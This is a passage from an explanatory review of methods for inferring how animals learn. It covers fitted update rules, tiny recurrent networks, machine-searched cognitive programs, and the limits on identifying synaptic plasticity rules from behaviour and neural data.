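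The learning rate may change during training. Geadah and Pillow's model fit better when they let the rate vary. The rate rose on average in mice on the standard training programme, which introduces fainter patterns gradually, but fell in a different group that saw all the patterns from the start. Liu and colleagues found no benefit in fitting separate recurrent networks to the first and second halves of training, possibly because a recurrent network can already represent gradual changes in how a mouse learns.

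Three studies have now inferred harmful updates after errors, but they are not independent, because Pillow worked on all three and each used mice from the International Brain Laboratory and a logistic model of choice. Ashwood and colleagues also studied rats from a different laboratory, which makes it less likely that baselines are needed only for this one task.

### Predicting choices directly

Another approach uses a recurrent network to predict the animal's next action from its last action and the outcome. There is no separate update rule; the network's changing activity represents whatever the animal has learned, much as in recurrent meta-reinforcement learning.

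Large networks of this kind predict well but are hard to understand, so Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) used very small ones in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*. They studied six tasks in which monkeys, rats, mice or people tracked changing rewards. Networks with one to four units predicted the animals' choices better than over 30 standard models did, and about as well as larger networks. Predicting human behaviour in more complicated tasks required 5 to 20 units.

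With one unit, the learner's whole state is a single number, its current preference for one action over the other. Ji-An and colleagues can therefore plot the change in preference against the current preference for each combination of action and reward. For a learner with one value and the simple update ηδ, each plot would be a straight line, because the prediction error falls linearly as the value rises. They found departures from such standard rules, including learning rates that vary with the current preference.

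Even a tiny network has 40 to 80 parameters, compared with 2 to 10 in a standard model, so the network needs more data. The tiny networks needed 500 to 3,000 trials per subject before they did better than the standard models. The researchers reduced this by training a large network on all the subjects and then training a tiny one to imitate its predictions for a single subject. In one mouse's data, this cut the requirement from 3,000 trials to 350.

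Liu and colleagues tested an eight-unit network on mice learning the wheel task. On mice left out of training, it scored −60,564, almost the same as REINFORCE and well below their recurrent model. Its score was much closer to the recurrent model's when it predicted later choices by the same mice. A network that predicts choices directly has to learn from the data both how a mouse reacts to a pattern and how those reactions change. The logistic model already specifies how the mouse reacts, which seems to help most when generalising to a new animal.

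### Searching for readable programs

A search can also produce a model that people can read. In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) had a language model write short programs, each a hypothesis about how a subject learns from reward and chooses. The outer loop kept the programs that best predicted the subject's recorded choices. On data from three species, the search found programs that predicted choices better than the best models designed by people.

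A program that fits well can still be very hard to understand. Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* with a two-stage search. The first stage uses AlphaEvolve, the program search that also improved an algorithm for poker-like games, to find the programs that fit best. The second looks for simpler programs whose fit stays above a set minimum. The researchers fit each program's few parameters, such as learning rates, separately for each subject.

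On five datasets from people, monkeys, rats and flies, the best programs from the first stage predicted choices as well as recurrent networks on average, but these programs were long, repetitive and far more complicated than hand-designed models. When the minimum required fit was set lowest, the second stage reduced an estimate of the effort needed to understand the programs by about 90%, making them simpler than the hand-designed models. Nearly all the programs, simplified or not, predicted choices better than the hand-designed models.

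One discovery comes from people who repeatedly chose among four keys, each giving between 1 and 100 points. In the usual model, a key's value moves part of the way towards each new reward. In the simplified programs, the latest reward replaces the old value completely, while the values of the other three keys drift towards the recent average reward.

Suppose someone gets 80 points from a key and then 50 from the same key. In the new model, the 80 no longer affects the value of that key, but it has raised the values of the other three. An earlier high reward should therefore encourage the person to switch, whereas in the usual model it encourages them to stay. Kasenberg and colleagues checked the data and found the pattern the new model predicts. This is stronger evidence than a slightly better fit, because they derived the prediction from the program and then tested it separately.

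### Why learning from scratch is harder to model

The tiny networks and the programs have succeeded most clearly in tasks where the subject already knows the options and only has to track how rewarding each one is. Geadah and Pillow point out that such tasks let experimenters change one thing at a time, usually the chance of reward. De novo learning is harder to model for several reasons.

The first is how often an animal repeats the learning being studied. In the reversal task that Ji-An and colleagues analysed, two monkeys provided 190 blocks of trials and had to adjust every time the better option changed. A mouse learns the wheel task only once, so more data on how the rule behaves in the early stage, when the mouse's weights are close to zero, can come only from other mice.

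The rule must also account for more. When two options differ only in how often they are rewarded, a few numbers can summarise everything the animal has learned. In the wheel task, the update after a reward also depends on which side the pattern was on and how faint it was. A standard model is a good starting point for an experienced animal, which usually has a sensible strategy. A novice may favour one side for days or become inattentive, and no standard theory predicts when this will happen.

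Some changes in behaviour don't seem to follow from individual trials. *Infinite hidden Markov models can dissect the complexities of learning* describes the behaviour of more than 100 mice as they learned to detect patterns of varying contrast. Its model represents behaviour as a series of states, adding a new state when a mouse starts to do something new, and has no update rule. Most mice went through three stages of understanding the task, but new behaviour often appeared at the start of a session, and a mouse's early bias did not predict its later one.

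A rule that changes the weights only after each trial can't produce a change in behaviour overnight. Geadah and Pillow allow larger random changes between days, and Liu and colleagues give their networks a signal when a new day begins. Both adjustments help a model track the mouse's behaviour across days, but neither explains what the mouse learned or forgot between sessions.

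## Can the data single out one rule?

A rule that predicts an animal's choices well may still be wrong, because a different rule might predict them equally well. Identifiability concerns whether the available data could, even in principle, distinguish one rule from another. Some experiments can't separate two rules however long they run, and others would need far more data than anyone has.

### Rules that an experiment can't separate

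Suppose one plasticity rule changes a synapse by 0.1x and another changes it by 0.1x², where x is the activity of the neuron before the synapse. If x is always 0 or 1, the two rules make the same changes. At x = 0.5, the changes are 0.05 and 0.025, so intermediate activity would distinguish the rules. Mehta and colleagues, who give this example, set the typical activity in their simulated odour task to 0.75 instead of 1 for this reason.

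The same problem affects rewards. In the wheel task, a mouse gets a drink or nothing, so a rule that depends on r fits exactly as well as one that depends on r². An experimenter who sometimes gave a double drink could tell the two rules apart.

The data must also include errors to single out one rule. In the earlier example, a learner's weight w changed by a after a correct choice and by b after an error. If the animal never errs, b has no effect on the likelihood, so every value of b fits equally well. Gradient descent would leave b at its starting value. A neural network used as the update rule would still output a weight change for errors, but it would be extrapolating from correct choices.

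Real mice make plenty of errors, but some situations are still rare. Liu and colleagues examined the effect of errors only at positive stimulus weights because the mice's weights were mostly positive. They also looked at runs of at most four rewarded or unrewarded trials because longer runs would have risked extrapolation.

### How much one choice reveals

Even when two rules differ, a single choice contains little information about them. In the logistic model, the information that one choice gives about the stimulus weight is

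p(1 − p)s²

where p is the probability of a rightward choice and s is the contrast of the pattern. At full contrast (s = 1), this is 0.25 if the animal is guessing and 0.0475 if it chooses right 95% of the time. An expert's choice is therefore about a fifth as informative as a guess.

With N independent choices, the standard error of the estimated weight is 1/√(Np(1 − p)). If 100 identical animals each make one choice with p = 0.5, the standard error is 0.2. Learning on a typical trial changes the weight by much less. To measure a change of 0.01 between two trials with a standard error of 0.01, a researcher would need about 80,000 animals. Researchers can infer a rule only because they assume that the same rule applies on every trial, which lets them combine thousands of trials.

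Liu and colleagues proved that the standard error of a weight change goes to zero as the number of animals grows, but only for two trials and one weight that starts at the same value in every animal. They leave a general theory of identifiability to future work.

Liu and colleagues also tested in simulations how the starting weight affects the inferred rule. The typical error in the inferred weight changes was 0.013 when the simulated mice started with a stimulus weight of −2, 0.024 at 0, and 0.029 at 2. Mice that start at −2 are usually wrong at first, so as they improve they pass through a stage of guessing, when their choices are most informative. The researchers suggest that experimenters could learn more from animals that begin below chance. However, an experimenter might have to teach the animals the opposite task first, and they would then be relearning instead of learning from scratch.

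### Good predictions from the wrong weights

Mehta and colleagues simulated animals with several plasticity rules, fitted a rule to each animal's choices and compared the inferred synaptic weights with the true ones. The table shows four of these tests, all using the Taylor-series version of the method. R² is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a match no better than always predicting the average. The last column shows how much the fitted rule reduced the misfit to the choices, compared with a model that never learns. In the rules, r is the reward minus the average recent reward, and y is the activity of the neuron after the synapse.

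| True rule for Δw | R², weights | R², neural activity | Misfit removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| xr | 0.78 | 0.94 | 62% |
| xr − 0.05w | 0.70 | 0.86 | 52% |
| xr² − 0.05y | 0.96 | 0.97 | 34% |
| xywr − 0.05r | 0.41 | 0.51 | 84% |

The rule in the last row fit behaviour best but estimated the weights worst. When a neural network represented the rule instead, R² for the weights was only 0.27, although the fit still removed 80% of the misfit. The rule in the third row shows the opposite pattern. Some learners choose more randomly than others, so even the correct rule may leave much of their behaviour unexplained. How well a rule fits behaviour is therefore only weak evidence of whether the estimated weights are right.

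Weights can be hard to infer from behaviour for at least two reasons. If two inputs are always active together, weights of 1 and 3 produce the same output as weights of 2 and 2. Large weights are also hard to tell apart. In a logistic model with an input of 1, a weight of 5 produces an error about once in 150 choices and a weight of 10 about once in 22,000, so a few hundred choices could hardly distinguish them.

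Longer records did not reliably solve the problem. When Mehta and colleagues extended the simulated record for the first rule in the table from 240 to 960 trials, the share of misfit removed rose from 62% to 74%, but R² for the weights fell from 0.78 to 0.53. They suspect overfitting, but these figures are averages of only three runs.

### Different rules, similar activity

Recordings of neurons contain much more information than choices do, but several rules may still fit them. In *Indistinguishable network dynamics can emerge from unalike plasticity rules* (2023), Ramesh and colleagues simulated a neuron with three inputs whose synapses followed Oja's rule. In a copy of the simulation, they replaced Oja's rule with a neural network. They trained this network to produce activity that a second network could not distinguish from the original's, while training the second network to tell the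 two apart.

The fitted rule closely reproduced the statistics of the neuron's activity, but it was not Oja's rule. Oja's rule makes the weights converge to the main direction in which the inputs vary, which never happened under the fitted rule. When the researchers let the rule use more information, such as the average of all the weights, they found other rules that also matched the activity.

The paper's reviewers at the journal eLife doubted that this shows a fundamental ambiguity. The method compared only the activity after the synapses, without relating it to the inputs. Suppose a neuron's output is y = wx and we observe only that y = 1. The weight w could be 2 with an input x of 0.5, or both could be 1. If we also record x, we can calculate w at every step and see how it changes. One reviewer pointed out that Oja's rule is a polynomial and that no other polynomial gives the same values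 everywhere, so complete data from this simple neuron could in principle identify it. In its assessment, eLife called the evidence incomplete beyond the paper's specific simulations.

Mehta and colleagues recovered Oja's rule with a method that used the inputs and matched the activity step by step, which supports the reviewers' explanation. They expect unlimited data to single out one rule, but report that their method can fail to find a unique, simple rule even with extensive data. Experimenters always have limited data, so a rule that can be identified only with unlimited data is still ambiguous to them.

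### Families of rules in spiking networks

The ambiguity is greater when several kinds of synapse change at once and the data constrain them only loosely. In *Meta-learning families of plasticity rules in recurrent spiking networks using simulation-based inference* (2023), Confavreux, Ramesh and colleagues searched for rules in networks of neurons that communicate by brief pulses called spikes, as most real neurons do. Their method simulates many candidate rules, discards those that violate a constraint, and repeats this with increasingly strict constraints. It produces a family of acceptable rules instead of a single best one.

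Krouglova, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Multifidelity simulation-based inference for computationally expensive simulators*, studied a version of this problem with 4,096 excitatory neurons, which make other neurons more active, and 1,024 inhibitory neurons, which make others less active. Each kind of neuron connects to both kinds, so there are four types of synapse. Six numbers define the rule for each type, so a complete set of rules has 24 numbers. The researchers accepted a set if the neurons' average firing rates settled between 1 and 50 spikes per second.

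Two average firing rates, one for each kind of neuron, can't determine 24 numbers, so many sets of rules pass. Finding them is slow because simulating two minutes of activity takes about five minutes on one processor. Krouglova and colleagues first trained their inference network on a nearly instantaneous approximation, which raised the proportion of proposed rules with acceptable firing rates by almost 30%.

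Later work suggests that stability is a weak constraint. In *Balancing complexity, performance and plausibility to meta learn plasticity rules*, Confavreux, Agnes and colleagues (2025) found rules for each of the four synapse types that stabilised spiking networks when acting alone. In *Memory by a thousand rules*, Confavreux, Harrington and colleagues (2025) found thousands of four-rule combinations that kept networks stable.

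According to *Memory by accident* (2025), almost all the rules selected for stability also gave networks simple forms of memory, such as recognising a familiar stimulus. Evidence that an animal's brain circuit is stable and recognises familiar stimuli would therefore rule out very few of these rules.

These families show that a few general properties of a network reveal little about its rules. The searches did not require the simulated neurons to match an animal's neurons one by one, so detailed recordings could still reveal more.

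### Sources of error

Even an identifiable rule can come out wrong if the researcher's assumptions are wrong. Liu and colleagues measured the effect of two common problems by simulating mice that learned by REINFORCE:

| Problem | Typical error in inferred weight changes |
|---|---|
| None | 0.013 |
| Random weight changes, half the size of the learning rate | 0.035 |
| Random weight changes, as large as the learning rate | 0.065 |
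| Starting weight wrong by 0.5 | 0.027 |
| Starting weight wrong by 1 | 0.045 |
| Starting weight wrong by 2 | 0.152 |

**Noise and unrecorded neurons.** The fitted model of Liu and colleagues has no random component, so fitting it treats random weight changes as effects of the rule. Mehta and colleagues found that recording noise also reduced accuracy in their tests on neural activity. With few recorded neurons and a lot of noise, their method no longer narrowed the rule to a few clear terms.

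**Starting weights.** A wrong starting weight makes every later weight wrong too, unless the inferred rule compensates. For the real mice, Liu and colleagues set the starting weights to zero, since untrained animals usually perform at chance. Fitting them instead made no significant difference. Wrong starting weights are probably a more serious problem for synapses in a large circuit, where chance performance reveals little about individual weights.

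When data were pooled from simulated mice, half of which learned quickly and half slowly, the inferred rule lay between the two and described neither group. Fitting each animal separately, as Geadah and Pillow did, avoids this.

A wrong model of how animals make decisions can distort the inferred learning rule. Liu and colleagues simulated animals for which a context signal determined how much weight each of two cues received, then fitted a model that instead added the cues and the context together. The error in the inferred rule was 62% larger than with the correct model, because the rule included part of the decision process.

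Mehta and colleagues warn that a wrong model of the circuit could lead to the wrong rule, since even a detailed wiring map may lack information that matters for plasticity. Their method worked as well with 1,000 hidden neurons as with 10, but this result assumes that all the synapses share one rule. The spiking networks have four rules, so they violate that assumption.

Adding ten irrelevant inputs to the simulated task instead of one made the error 35% larger. With 100 irrelevant inputs, the method of Liu and colleagues missed the rule's main features. With three times as much data, the method recovered them, though the error was still large. Experimenters who add variables to a model in case they matter therefore need more data.

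Liu and colleagues also repeated their fits to the real mice with three random starting points for the neural networks. The resulting rules predicted choices about equally well and shared the same main features, such as harmful updates after errors, but differed modestly in detail. The data can therefore support conclusions about particular features of the rule without determining the whole function. This test can't detect every error, because all three fits used the same mice and the same model of how they choose.

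### Experiments that separate rules

If ordinary recordings are consistent with several rules, researchers can ask a narrower question or change the experiment. In one example described by Mehta and colleagues, Nayebi and colleagues (2020) used a classifier to distinguish four classes of learning rule from statistics of a network, such as the mean and variance of its activities or weights. This doesn't require estimating every term of a rule. For example, a statistic from early in learning would separate Oja's rule from the rule Δw = 1 − w, even though both can reach the same final weight. But the classifier can only output one of its four classes, even if the brain uses a fifth kind of rule.

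The other example uses a brain-machine interface, a device that converts recorded neural activity into an action such as moving a cursor. When an animal moves its arm, researchers don't know exactly how each neuron affects the movement. With an interface, they set how the recorded activity controls the action, so they can calculate which change in activity would have reduced the error.

Suppose the interface places a cursor at

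0.6y₁ + 0.8y₂

where y₁ and y₂ are the activities of two neurons, and the cursor stops short of its target. An animal could learn by reinforcement, varying its activity at random and keeping the variations that bring more reward. On average, y₁ and y₂ would then rise in the ratio 0.6 to 0.8. Or it could use supervised learning, in which an internal model of the interface converts the error into a correction for each neuron. If that model still reflects an earlier mapping in which only the first neuron counted, only y₁ will rise.

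Both animals move the cursor closer to the target, so their behaviour could look the same, but their neural activity changes in directions 53° apart. The average directions would be identical if the internal model were accurate, so experimenters should look soon after they change the mapping, while the model is still inaccurate. In 2022, Portes and colleagues proposed distinguishing supervised from reinforcement learning in a recurrent network by measuring changes in the flow field, which describes how the network's activity changes from each state. One of the eLife reviewers recommended this kind of work as a model for designing more informative experiments.

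Another approach is to find a few quantities that are enough to predict how performance improves. Zavatone-Veth, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Summary statistics of learning link changing neural representations to behavior*, call these summary statistics. Their simplest example is a single artificial neuron with D random inputs and weights w, which learns to reproduce the answers of another neuron with weights w*. Two numbers determine how well it does on new inputs:

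Q = (w · w)/D and R = (w · w*)/D

Suppose the answers are yes or no, w* is scaled so that (w* · w*)/D = 1, Q = 1 and R = 0.8. The two sets of weights are then 37° apart, and the neurons disagree on about 20% of inputs. Both figures are the same whether there are a thousand weights or a million.

For very wide networks with many layers, the summary statistics are tables that compare pairs of inputs, x and x'. One table, Φ, measures how similarly a layer responds to them. Another, G̃, measures how well the signals that the learning rule uses match the true gradients. The network's output f(x) then changes at the rate

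−(average over x' of [sum over layers of G̃(x, x') Φ(x, x')] × ∂L/∂f(x'))

where L is the loss. Two networks with the same Φ can therefore learn at different speeds. If G̃ were 1 in one network and 0.2 in the other, with everything else equal, the first would learn five times as fast. Neuroscientists often measure Φ, but Φ alone can't reveal the rule, and theorists have not yet worked out how to estimate G̃ reliably from recordings.

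Summary statistics help with unrecorded neurons. Because they are averages, researchers can estimate them from a large enough sample of neurons and don't have to follow the same neurons from day to day. This works less well if different types of neuron play different parts in learning. Averaging also discards information, since the activity of individual neurons can change completely while the averages stay the same. Summary statistics are therefore better suited to separating broad classes of rule than to finding the exact rule at a synapse.

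Azizpour Lindi, Chaubey and colleagues (2025) used neural data to narrow the possible rules. Plasticity rules measured in tissue outside the body vary widely, so learned behaviour may depend on a particular combination of them. The researchers studied how activity that prepares a movement develops in the anterior lateral motor cortex as animals learn a task with a delay before the response. They constrained an attractor network (a model whose activity settles into stable patterns) to reproduce the recorded activity, and looked for the combination of rules that could account for it. Their answer depends on whether the attractor network is a good model of that part of the cortex.
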